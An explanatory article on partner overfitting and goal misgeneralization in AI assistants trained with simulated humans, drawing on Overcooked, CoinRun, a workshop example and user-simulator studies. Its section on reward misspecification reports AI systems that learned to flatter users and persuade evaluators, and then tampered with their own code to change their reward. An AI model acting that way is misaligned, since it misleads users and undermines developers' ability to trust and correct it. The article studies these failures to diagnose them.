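# Partner overfitting: wrong goal or lack of skill when an AI trained on simulated humans fails with real ones

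## How assistants are trained with simulated humans, and how they fail with real ones

Partner overfitting is performance that an AI system gains with its training partner but loses with other partners. It arises in cooperative tasks and matters most for AI assistants, because they end up working with people. Reinforcement learning, which improves a program by trial and error against a numerical reward, takes millions of time steps of practice even in a small video game. People cannot supply that much practice, so researchers write or train a program to play the human's part. This program is called a simulated human, or a user simulator if the assistant is a language model. The assistant becomes good at working with the program, but when it works with a real person, it sometimes blocks their way or spoils what they were making.

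An assistant trained with simulated humans may fail with real ones because it learned the wrong goal, or because it has the right goal but lacks the skill to pursue it with an unfamiliar partner. These two problems can look the same from outside but need different fixes, so it helps to begin with what training with a simulated human optimises.

### The assistance game

Researchers usually describe helping as a game between two players who share a goal that only one of them knows. An early version comes from Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2007): a program watches someone pursue a goal it cannot observe and chooses actions that lower her total cost. The person in that model is part of the environment, and she does nothing to make her goal clearer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned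 her into a player with choices of her own. Their game, now better known as an assistance game, has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, s;
- two sets of actions, one for the human (aH) and one for the assistant (aR);
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, aH, aR), which gives the probability of each next state;
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, where θ encodes what the human wants;
- a reward R(s, aH, aR; θ), the same for both players;
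- a starting distribution over s and θ, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a randomly chosen state and θ, and only the human sees θ. At each step both players act, and each sees what the other did. The assistant has to work out θ from the human's behaviour. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, gives the example of a coding task, where θ could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass. The human has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, though no rule requires either, because the pair gets more reward when the assistant is better informed.

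A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy πH can depend on θ, while the assistant's policy πR can depend only on the history of states and actions. Any pair of policies has an expected total score:

J(πH, πR) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aHₜ, aRₜ; θ) ]

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is a best pair of policies in which the assistant needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ (a probability for each possible value). But a best pair requires the two players to settle their policies together in advance, and they concede that nobody can program the person. More recent theory still uses the best pair as the measure of success. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues define "assistance regret" as the shortfall from the best joint policies in hindsight, and give the first provably efficient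 learning algorithms for games that the two players repeat many times.

### Training against one fixed human

In practice, developers pick one human policy, πH, and keep it fixed. In each round of training, they draw a θ, give it to the simulated human, let both players act, add up the reward, and adjust the assistant to score higher. This process searches for a best response, the assistant policy that maximises J(πH, πR) for that particular πH. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding a best response is equivalent to solving a single-agent problem under partial observation (a "partially observable Markov decision process", or POMDP). In this problem, the simulated human's moves are part of how the environment behaves, and θ is the hidden part of the state.

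An ideal solver of this problem would revise its belief about θ after each human action by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ πH(aH | s, θ) × old belief in θ

The assistant uses the simulated human's policy both to predict what she will do next and to infer what she wants from what she has done. With a different person, both the predictions and the inferences can be wrong.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a small example of a robot misreading a person's behaviour. The robot may walk on the pavement and must learn from one human demonstration whether it may also walk on the grass. A "literal" human is only trying to reach her destination, so if grass is allowed she takes grass or pavement equally often. A "pedagogic" human wants to teach the robot, so if grass is allowed she always takes it. If she takes the pavement, a robot that starts from even odds and models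 her as literal should put the probability that grass is allowed at one third, while one that models her as pedagogic should put it at zero. If she was in fact literal and took the pavement by chance, the second robot will avoid grass it was allowed to cross.

The definition of a best response gives no protection here. It guarantees that no other assistant does better with πH, and it is silent about every other human. Milli and Dragan turn this into a short proof. Let H0 be the literal human and H1 the pedagogic one, let R0 and R1 be the robots that respond best to each, and let U be the shared payoff. Then

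U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

The first step holds because R1 is the best response to H1, and the last holds because R0 is the best response to H0. The middle step assumes only that H1 does at least as well with R0 as the literal human, H0, does. R1 therefore forms the best of the four pairs when it works with H1, the human it expects, and the worst when it works with H0.

Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on demonstrations from an earlier experiment, in which sixty people steered through a grid whose coloured tiles could be safe or dangerous. Some participants played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch. As the proof predicts, R1 guessed the rewards significantly less well from literal people than R0 did from people who were teaching. But R1 also did slightly, though not significantly, worse than R0 with the people who *were* teaching,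 which the proof rules out for its idealised H1. Milli and Dragan's explanation is that real people vary in how much they teach, and they found some support for it. The model of a teacher came from cognitive science, was fitted to human data and predicted what people did fairly well, so predictive accuracy alone is not a sufficient test of a simulated human.

An assistant with the wrong model of a person can be worse than no assistant. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who learn their own preferences by trying the options. An assistant with the correct model of how the person learns improved results for all four imperfect learning strategies tested. An assistant that assumed the person already knew their preferences and only made occasional mistakes could leave them worse off than if they had no help.

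A sensible person may have good reason to act differently from a sensible simulated one, as an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows. A human makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose each paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and each staple 0.51, and the robot expects her to make whatever she values most at that moment. If she does, she makes two staples, the robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, and the total value is 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. By violating the robot's assumption, she loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains about 4 overall. The mismatch does no harm in this case because she exploits it, which a person who doesn't know how the robot interprets her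 choices can't do.

### The Overcooked experiments

Much of the experimental work on this problem starts from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). At the time, self-play, in which a program practises against copies of itself, had produced systems that beat human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft without encountering humans in training. Carroll and colleagues argued that the problem hadn't shown up because these games were competitive. In a zero-sum game, a system that plans for the worst case can only gain when its opponent errs. In their example, it expects 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, a system that expects its partner to play the best move can do badly if the partner errs. In the example, the system chooses the branch worth 8 points, the human then makes the wrong move, and both get 1, the worst possible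 outcome.

The test used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points, as often as they can in 400 steps. Some of the five kitchens were so cramped that the cooks could collide, and in others neither cook could finish a soup alone.

For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and randomly split the recordings in half. They trained a model on each half to imitate human play, a technique called behaviour cloning. One model served as a training partner, and the other, the "proxy human", stood in for a real person during testing. They could then compare an agent trained with the first model to agents trained with themselves or with a small population of similar agents.

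The self-trained agents scored very well with self-trained partners. With the proxy human, their scores fell so far that they struggled to match an agent that simply imitated human play. Part of this drop came from having a weaker partner, so Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly with the proxy human and used its score as the upper limit for that partner. The self-trained agents scored well below this limit, while the agent trained with the first human model came closer to it.

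A side experiment with planning algorithms is perhaps the clearest demonstration that a best response to one partner can fail with another. A planner that had an exact model of the proxy human did well with it. A planner that used the other human model got stuck in loops with the proxy human and earned little or nothing once it was stuck, even though the two models were built from halves of the same recordings and were about as similar as two simulated humans can be. The experiment covered only two kitchens, and both human models always took their most likely action, which makes loops more likely.

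The pattern held with real people but was weaker. Sixty participants recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model beat both kinds of self-trained agent overall (p = .01 and p < .01). It was clearly ahead in three kitchens and roughly equal in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by adapting to the agents, which the proxy human could not do. The appendix to *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* adds that the main analysis leaves out the games of many participants who made little effort to cook and mostly watched the agent or stood in its way, apparently to see where it would break. With those games included, the advantage over plain self-play just misses significance (p = .06). People who test a new assistant in this way are real users too, so the weaker result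 deserves some weight.

In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot instead, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents relied on traffic flowing in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Agents that instead trained with a competent human model from the start often never learned to cook well and left the model to score the points, so in most kitchens Carroll and colleagues began with self-play and phased the human model in.

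### Wrong goal or missing skill

In Overcooked, the assistant has no θ to learn, because both cooks already know that the goal is to make soup. Shah, who co-wrote the study, has defended using such a game to study assistants. An assistance game requires an assistant to learn what the human wants and to coordinate with her. Deep reinforcement learning has trouble doing both at once, and scaled-up versions of the whole game end up with little strategy in them. Most researchers had therefore worked on learning preferences, usually simplifying away the second player. But even an assistant that knew exactly what the human wanted would have to work alongside her without getting in the way. Coordination is thus a subproblem of the assistance game, and researchers can study it separately by giving the agent the true reward. Shah also thinks this subproblem is worth solving even if assistance games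 turn out to be the wrong framework, since AI systems will still have to work with agents unlike themselves.

An alternative to studying humans is to train an assistant that adapts to any partner, but the wider the range of partners it must work with, the less it can assume about any of them. For example, two people who must say the same word, "heads" or "tails", without conferring will probably succeed, because they share a sense of which is the natural choice. An assistant paired with a completely arbitrary partner has no such shared sense to rely on.

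Shah defends the approach but cautions that it may not settle whether a trained system ends up pursuing the objective it was trained on. A system can learn a different goal even when the reward is correct, because training selects a program for how it behaves in the practice rounds, and many different programs behave well there. For example, if the partner always uses the top pot, a program that tries to "help get soup out" and one that tries to "serve from the top pot" earn the same points.

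Strouse, McKee and colleagues, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), observed that self-play and similar methods produce agents that "overfit to their training partners". They trained their own agent with a varied population of partners at different skill levels, a method called Fictitious Co-Play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) tested an agent of this type in an Overcooked kitchen that offered both onions and tomatoes, with a human who preferred tomatoes. The agent ignored her trips to the tomatoes and added onions to her pots, and the mixed soups were worth nothing. This could have happened because the agent had learned to make onion soup whatever its partner wanted, or because it had learned to complete the team's orders but couldn't work out which one she was filling from a style of play it had never met.

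Researchers now also train language-model assistants with simulated users, over many turns of conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) calls this a key use of user simulators. When such an assistant fails with a real person, the same question arises of whether it learned to serve the simulated user's habits, or learned to help but lacks the skill to do so with real people.

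## Defining the possible faults before testing for them

An assistant in a workshop has to find its way around the benches and fetch the tool a person needs next, either a hammer or a screwdriver. It can see where she looks but not which tool she needs. The simulated person it trained with always glanced at the needed tool. Real people do so only 40% of the time and otherwise glance at the other tool, perhaps because they have just put it down. The assistant always brought the right tool in training, but it brings real people the right one only 40% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

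Several faults could explain this score. The assistant may have learned to fetch the tool that people look at. It may be trying to fetch the needed tool but wrongly believe that a glance reveals which one that is. The programmers may have written a reward function that rewarded matching the glance. The assistant may also lack skill. For example, if real people glance a second later than the simulated one did, it might shuttle between the benches and bring nothing.

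Researchers usually sort such failures into two kinds. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses "capability misgeneralization" when a system acts incompetently in new conditions, and "goal misgeneralization" when it competently advances a high-level goal other than the intended one. Applying these terms requires knowing what counts as competence and a goal. Three attempts to define them exactly give different answers, and the differences matter for assistants.

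### A goal as the best explanation of behaviour

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. The best known uses CoinRun, a platform video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

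Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and also made the coin invisible. The agent earned almost as much reward as before, so it had apparently collected most of its coins by running into them on the way.

In both versions of the game, the agent kept its skills and used them to reach the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues' informal definition follows this pattern: goal misgeneralization occurs if an agent earns little of the training reward R in new conditions because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′. To say exactly when an agent "appears to optimise" something, they borrow a distinction between agents and devices from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. A device is a fixed rule that turns observations into actions. An agent is a system whose actions make sense as the pursuit of some reward. Given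 a trajectory τ, the record of what the system did, one computes how probable that record is under each description:

p_agent(τ) = Σ over rewards R of p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ over devices d of p(τ | d) × prior(d)

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new conditions and p_agent is larger than p_device on average over its trajectories. We can then use Bayes' rule to infer which rewards best explain the behaviour.

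Langosco and colleagues tested the formula on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. One kind of trajectory took the shortest path to the square where the goal used to be. Another imitated a system that had memorised a single route. It moved at random for up to 50 steps, and if it crossed the route, it followed it to the end. The formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that the first kind came from an agent and 0.0674 that the second did, so it classified both correctly.

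These figures come from trajectories that the researchers scripted to imitate known failures, not from the behaviour of a trained system. The result therefore shows that the formula can sort clean cases, but not that it can sort the behaviour of a trained network. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A useful prior over objectives is hard to write down, the sums soon become too large to compute, and systems of several agents don't fit naturally into the framework. The last limit matters here because an assistant and a person form a system of several agents.

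In the workshop, the verdict would depend on two choices that the formula leaves open. One is what a device can observe. In the grid experiment, a device detected only the kind of square in front of it. If a device in the workshop can detect the person's eye movements, "go where she looks" is a simple device, and it may explain the fetching as well as any goal does. It would be better evidence of a goal if the assistant still reached the tool after someone rearranged the benches, because a simple reflex would be a poor explanation for that.

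The other choice is how much the hypothetical agent knows. Suppose the assistant fetches the tool the person glances at ten times out of ten, but the person needs that tool only four times. Compare an agent that wants to fetch the glanced-at tool with one that wants to fetch the needed tool, and suppose each accidentally picks up the wrong tool for its goal one time in ten. If the second agent knows which tool is needed, it must have slipped six times, so the record is 9⁶, or about 531,000, times as likely under the first agent. If the second agent instead believes that glances always reveal the need, both agents would aim for the same tool each time, and the record is equally likely under either. Langosco and colleagues' formula sums over possible rewards but not over possible beliefs. Unless an investigator adds beliefs to it, an assistant with the right goal and a false belief will look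 like one with the wrong goal.

### A capability as whatever quick tuning brings out

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would cover any learning system, including language models that never went through reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with teaching it the task from scratch. Tuning could mean a better prompt or a little extra training. The model's behaviour is "consistent with a goal" if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. On this account, the model need not represent the goal or desire to reach it.

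Shah and colleagues then say that goal misgeneralization occurs in a new setting if the model has the capabilities the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues require that the model be capable of the intended task, which the earlier definition from Langosco and colleagues does not, and this can change the diagnosis. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed place might not recognise it elsewhere. They would still call this goal misgeneralization, since the agent competently runs to the wrong place. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability if no quick tuning could get the agent to recognise the coin.

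The same question arises for the Overcooked agent that kept adding onions to the pots of a partner who was making tomato soup. Its behaviour looks goal-directed and its reward was low, which may be enough to meet Langosco and colleagues' definition. Testing it against Shah and colleagues' definition would mean giving the agent a few games with such partners and comparing its learning speed with that of an untrained agent. If it learns much faster, it had the skill but the wrong goal, whereas if it takes just as long, it lacked the skill.

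"Quickly" has no threshold, and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional. A few games with a tomato cook could also teach the agent both that tomatoes matter and how to work with someone who uses them. The more the tuning resembles ordinary training, the weaker the evidence that the agent already had the skill, so success after a change of prompt is stronger evidence than success after a week of practice.

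This definition also makes goals relative to a setting. The simulated person always glances at the needed tool, so the workshop assistant's behaviour with that person is equally consistent with fetching the needed tool and fetching the glanced-at tool. Under this definition, the assistant has both goals, and only a change of partner can remove one. Asking which goal it "really" had during training therefore means asking how it would behave in another setting.

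### Competence under another utility function

The newest of the three definitions comes from work on honesty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) ask how to train an AI system to report what it believes about things its trainers cannot check. They describe the environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for chance events, decisions and utilities. They define an agent as a map from every possible change in the environment to a policy for dealing with it, and call an agent "robustly capable" if it has an optimal policy for every change. For example, a robustly capable weather reporter that learns its wind gauge has jammed stops repeating the gauge's reading of "no wind" and works from its prior expectations and the other instruments.

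An agent with training objective U misgeneralizes its goal, according to their Definition 9, if it meets two conditions:

- in the training conditions, it is robustly capable with respect to U;
- in the new conditions, it is robustly capable with respect to some other utility function Ũ, but its policies are very suboptimal with respect to U.

The first condition excludes an assistant that was never competent, such as the Overcooked agents that left all the cooking to their simulated partner. The second is stricter than what Shah and colleagues require, because the assistant must be optimal for the wrong goal. Hardly any trained system is exactly optimal at anything, so an investigator would have to relax this condition before using it. The strictness allows Friedl and colleagues to prove theorems, including one on when a training method that accepts any capable agent may produce one with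 the wrong goal.

That theorem concerns training conditions that are ambiguous between two objectives, meaning both objectives have the same optimal policies in every condition. The simulated person's perfect glances create this ambiguity.

Training can leave the goal ambiguous even when some situations separate the true goal from the proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a training situation "distinguishing" if a policy that is ideal for the proxy goal can fall short on the true goal by more than a set amount. Let α be the share of training situations that are distinguishing, and let ε be how far below the best possible average score a policy can fall and still pass as trained. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, they prove that if α is no larger than ε, some passing policy will pursue the proxy goal perfectly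 and do badly once distinguishing situations become common. For example, suppose that in 1% of rounds the simulated person looks at one tool while asking aloud for the other. An assistant that always follows her eyes scores 0.99 in training, so developers who stop training at 0.99 have no grounds for rejecting it. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to find such a policy.

Definition 9 is weak because it puts few restrictions on the other utility function. The clumsy assistant that shuttles between the benches would be optimal for a utility function that rewarded shuttling. Friedl and colleagues separately describe a "substantially divergent" utility function as one whose best policies are all very bad for U in at least some conditions. This would exclude a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, but not one that rewards shuttling. Langosco and colleagues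 can give such strange goals a very low prior, and Shah and colleagues ask that the goal correspond to a "non-trivial task". Under any of these definitions, an investigator should list the candidate goals before looking at the failures. Otherwise she can find a goal to fit any failure, and none would count as capability misgeneralization.

### An objective with two levels

In CoinRun, the right goal is the same in every level. In an assistance game it depends on θ, what this particular person wants, so the assistant's objective has two levels. The upper level is to serve whatever this person wants, and the lower level is the current estimate of what that is. In a single step, an assistant whose belief gives each possible θ a probability b(θ) would choose the action with the highest value of

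Σ over θ of b(θ) × R(s, aH, aR; θ)

Such an assistant can have the right R and still act badly because b is wrong. This can happen when a person doesn't behave like the model the assistant uses to infer her wishes, and the fault is then called human-model error. An assistant has a different fault if its objective doesn't include θ and it maximises a fixed reward of its own, such as a point for each tool the person glances at.

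Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, drew the same line for AI systems in general. He calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He means this "de dicto" (the AI aims to do whatever the person wants) rather than "de re" (the particular thing the AI is trying to do is what the person wants). Suppose an assistant thinks that someone likes apples and goes to buy some, but she prefers oranges. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned because it is trying to do what she wants, even though she does not want apples. He uses the word for motives and leaves out knowledge and ability. He grants that the de re reading would be defensible, but it would include many problems that he considers less urgent and expects to need different techniques.

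A definition based on behaviour can use only what the system does, which can leave the fault ambiguous. In an example from an appendix by Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to book flights by finding weights for cost, number of stops and night travel that predict a customer's past choices. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, meaning she likes cheap flights, strongly prefers non-stop ones and dislikes flying at night. Her past bookings fit many other weights equally well, and the assistant settles on 1, −5 and 2, as if she enjoyed paying more and flying at night. On the next booking it picks the worst flight on offer. Shah and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralization, but one could equally say that the assistant was trying to book what Alice wanted and had misread her preferences.

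There are good reasons for their choice. The booking assistant efficiently gives the user the wrong thing whichever explanation is true. It also has no real upper level, because it searches for weights once and then maximises whatever it found. Nothing Alice does later would change those weights.

A more general worry is that almost any apparently wrong goal can be explained by false beliefs instead. The CoinRun agent might want the coin and believe that it is always at the end of the level. If that possibility is enough to rule out a wrong goal, nothing will ever count as goal misgeneralization. This explanation is less plausible when the coin is in plain view, but one can always add that the agent doesn't recognise the coin there.

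The best reason for a separate category is that the same repair affects the two faults differently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers a system that plans with two internal models, one that predicts outcomes and one that scores them. Better predictions would probably reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the scoring model is biased, they can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

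The same reasoning applies if developers replace an assistant's false model of people with an accurate one. An assistant that aims to bring the needed tool will do so more often, while one that aims to bring the glanced-at tool will predict people's glances better and bring the wrong tool sooner.

An assistant with the right upper-level objective also has a reason to discover its own mistake. Christiano writes that an aligned assistant would decide whether to ask "apples or oranges?" by weighing how much the choice matters, how sure it is and how annoying the question would be. An assistant that only wants to buy apples has no use for the answer. The aligned assistant might still ask too many or too few questions if it misjudges how much the user dislikes interruptions.

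Human-model error does not fit neatly on the capability side either. If the assistant wrongly predicts the person's next move, it bumps into her or waits in the wrong place, which looks like lack of skill. But it fetches the wrong thing when it misjudges what she wants, and that looks like a wrong goal.

Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar overlap in agents that work alone. These agents plan by imagining intermediate states and trying to reach them, but some of those states are impossible. In one of his games, a player who picks up a sword can never drop it, yet an agent with the sword may plan a route through a state in which it has none. Zhao argues that correcting false beliefs about which states are reachable reduces both kinds of misgeneralization, because the agent judges its abilities better and chooses fewer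 bad targets. He considers the division into goals and capabilities sensible for describing behaviour, but his method does not depend on it.

Friedl and colleagues already have what is needed to state the difference exactly, though they use it for another purpose. They distinguish the true environment, M\*, from the agent's own model of it, Mᴬ. An honest answer, on their account, is the one that is most probable in Mᴬ, even if it is false in M\*. Their definition of goal misgeneralization, however, measures performance only in M\*. If both models are allowed in, the two faults look like this:

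- **Wrong objective:** the assistant's policy is best for some Ũ in the true environment.
- **Human-model error:** the assistant's policy is best for the intended U in the environment as the assistant models it, but bad for U in the true environment.

On balance, human-model error deserves its own name. An investigator can define it as the fault an assistant has when correcting its beliefs about people, and changing nothing else, would make it help. Purely behavioural tests are still likely to classify many of these cases as a wrong goal. That classification accurately describes what the assistant did, but developers would be mistaken to respond by retraining the goal of an assistant that only needed a better model of people.

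### A reward that was wrong from the start

All of this assumes the training reward was correct. If it was wrong, the assistant may have learned exactly what its developers taught it, and the fault is reward misspecification. Shah and colleagues, following earlier work at DeepMind, distinguish the objective the designers intend, the objective they use to build the system, and the objective that best describes what the system does. Reward misspecification is a gap between the first two, and goal misgeneralization is a gap between the last two.

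Langosco and colleagues note that a system with a misspecified reward behaves badly but scores well on that reward, whereas a system that has misgeneralized its goal scores badly on the reward it was trained with. An investigator can therefore run the original reward function on the failed sessions with real people. If the function rewards fetching the tool the person turned out to need, the workshop assistant scores 0.4 per fetch. If it rewards fetching the tool she glanced at, the assistant gets the maximum score even though she complains.

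Language-model assistants are especially prone to this fault because their reward often depends on someone's opinion of an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no more accurate. Similarly, if the reward is the approval of a simulated user who prefers confident answers, training will favour confidence.

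In the workshop, the simulated person always glances at the tool they need, so a reward for the needed tool and a reward for the glanced-at tool give the same score in every training round. The choice between them cannot have affected what the assistant learned, but it does affect the repair. Suppose the developers add simulated people who often look at the wrong tool. Following the glance then loses points under the reward for the needed tool, so training can correct the habit, but it still earns points under the reward for the glanced-at tool, so the added variety only reinforces the habit. If the reward is code, the developers can read it to find out which one they have. If it is the judgement of a human rater or another model, they may have to try it on the new rounds, since nobody may have decided how to score a case that never came up.

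One training run can contain both faults. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), AI systems rewarded for small kinds of cheating, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward. A bad reward caused the flattery, while the tampering came from how the systems extended that lesson to a new situation. An assistant trained on a simulated user's approval could likewise learn a habit that its developers rewarded by mistake and then, with real people, extend it to behavior that was never rewarded.

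### What happens as the assistants gain experience

If the workshop reward was correct, the assistants can still differ in how they respond to being wrong. After each fetch, the assistant sees whether the person uses the tool or gets the other one, so it finds out which tool she needed whichever one it brought.

Take an assistant that aims at the needed tool and is fairly confident in glances. Its belief about how often a glance is right is a Beta(9,1) distribution, which amounts to having already seen nine right glances and one wrong one. The mean is 0.9, so it fetches the tool that the person looks at. Each outcome adds one to the matching count. If 40% of real glances are right, then after n fetches its mean belief will be about

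(9 + 0.4n) / (10 + n)

This is 0.65 after 10 fetches and 0.5 after 40. After 50 it is 0.483, so the tool she did not look at is now the better choice. The assistant switches to fetching that one, and its score rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the highest possible from her glances alone.

The formula describes an average record, and individual records vary around it. The assistant switches as soon as it has seen nine more wrong glances than right ones. This takes 45 fetches on average, with a standard deviation of about 33, so a trial that stops after 30 fetches will miss the switch more than half the time.

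An assistant that aims for the tool its partner glanced at also starts at 0.4, but it never switches. It has succeeded every time by its own standard, so it sees no errors to correct in the outcomes.

A third assistant has the right goal, to fetch the needed tool, but it assumes with certainty that glances are right nine times in ten. It therefore attributes each wrong fetch to chance and doesn't change its behavior. Although it sees the same outcomes as the assistant that learns, it stays at 0.4 forever.

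The clumsy assistant, by contrast, does well when the glance comes early and badly when it comes late, whether or not the glance is right. It is hard to tell what is wrong with it from its average score. If it grabbed a tool at random whenever it lost track, it would score 0.5 on the late glances, more than the three competent assistants score at first. Shah and colleagues noticed the same thing in their experiments, where an agent that competently followed a misleading partner did far worse than one that acted at random.

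| Assistant | Score at first | Score in the long run | Verdict from behaviour alone | Actual fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the needed tool, can revise its belief | 0.4 | 0.6 | Wrong goal at first, no fault later | Human-model error, which experience corrects |
| Aims at the needed tool, certain of the glance | 0.4 | 0.4 | Wrong goal | Human-model error, which experience does not correct |
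| Aims at the glanced-at tool | 0.4 | 0.4 | Wrong goal | Goal misgeneralization |
| Breaks down when glances come late | Depends on timing | Depends on timing | No consistent goal | Capability misgeneralization |

The verdict on the assistant that can revise its belief depends on how long the investigator watches it. Over the first ten fetches, it competently does the wrong thing, and all three definitions could count this as goal misgeneralization, provided that scoring 0.4 instead of 0.6 is bad enough to meet Friedl and colleagues' criterion of "very suboptimal". Across a thousand fetches, its score is close to the best possible, and no definition would count it. None of the definitions specifies how long a trial should last. The early mistakes may hardly matter to a person who keeps the same assistant for a year, but a stranger who asks for one tool sees only the assistant's early behavior.

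The example also makes it easier for this assistant to switch than real training would. A belief as weak as Beta(9,1) is unlikely to last through training if the simulated person is never wrong. If the assistant starts with a uniform prior, Beta(1,1), and sees 1,000 correct glances, its belief becomes Beta(1001,1). Wrong glances must then outnumber right ones by more than 1,000 before it switches, which takes about 5,000 fetches with real people. After a million correct glances, it would take about five million.

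Training with one perfectly regular partner therefore leaves an assistant that could learn from its mistakes unable to do so in practice. It could avoid this by assuming that each new person may differ from the last and starting afresh with a weaker belief. But a single simulated person gives it no evidence about how much people differ, so the developers would have to supply that assumption or train it with a range of partners.

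If the person only glances at tools, an assistant that treats her glance as certain evidence of which tool she wants will bring the same tools as an assistant whose goal is to bring whatever she glances at, so observing more fetches won't distinguish them. A test that could distinguish them is for her to look at the screwdriver and say "hammer". If the first assistant could interpret speech and gave it more weight than the glance, it would bring the hammer, while the second would still bring the screwdriver.

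## Checking that the failure comes from the training partner

Suppose an assistant succeeds with 85% of simulated users and 65% of real ones. It may have overfitted to the simulator, or the simulated users may be easier to help. A user who states the whole request at once, answers every question and never loses patience will raise any assistant's score, even if that assistant never trained with such users.

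The effect can be large. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an AI agent changes flight bookings or shop orders for a customer, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. A language model usually plays the customer. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with real users, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer.

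Some of that gap may come from a change of agent. Phan and colleagues name GPT-5.5 as the agent, but their human success rate and other human reference figures match those in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.2. A newer agent would probably score higher with any customer.

The original comparison by Zhou and colleagues avoids this problem. They had 451 people play the customer across 165 tasks, tried 31 simulators on the same tasks, and used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent's success rate was 63.6% with people and higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The study didn't train the agent with these simulators, so most of the gap of up to 14 points is probably because the simulated customers were easier to serve than people. This isn't certain, because GPT-5.2 may have been trained with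 similar simulated customers before its release.

The simulated customers were easier for the agent because they gave more information at once and were more polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of messages were short and 49.0% were polite, compared with 29.0% and 15.3% for people. A simulated customer would often give a name, email address, order number and date in one message, where a person might write only that they needed help with a return. When things went wrong, people complained, while simulators tended to suggest politely that the agent try something else.

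Four models that specialise in imitating people erred in the other direction, giving success rates below the rate with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following a complicated role, not to greater realism. One of the models, UserLM-8B, was trained on the users' side of real chatbot conversations, yet it sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

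### Subtracting the difficulty of the partner

An investigator can correct for differences in how hard partners are to work with by measuring how much the same change of partner lowers the performance of an assistant that had no chance to overfit. She starts with cross-partner evaluation. She tests assistants trained with different simulated humans, pairing each assistant with every simulator and preferably including some simulators that none of them trained with. She also runs every test on the assistant as it was before this training.

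Let S(a, p) be the average score of assistant a with partner p. The excess drop is

[S(trained, old) − S(trained, new)] − [S(untrained, old) − S(untrained, new)]

where "old" is the training partner and "new" is an unfamiliar one. Rearranging the terms gives

[S(trained, old) − S(untrained, old)] − [S(trained, new) − S(untrained, new)]

The excess drop is therefore also the part of the training gain that disappears with the new partner. If it is zero, training helped equally with both partners, no matter how much harder the new one is to work with. If it exceeds the gain with the training partner, training made the assistant worse with the new partner.

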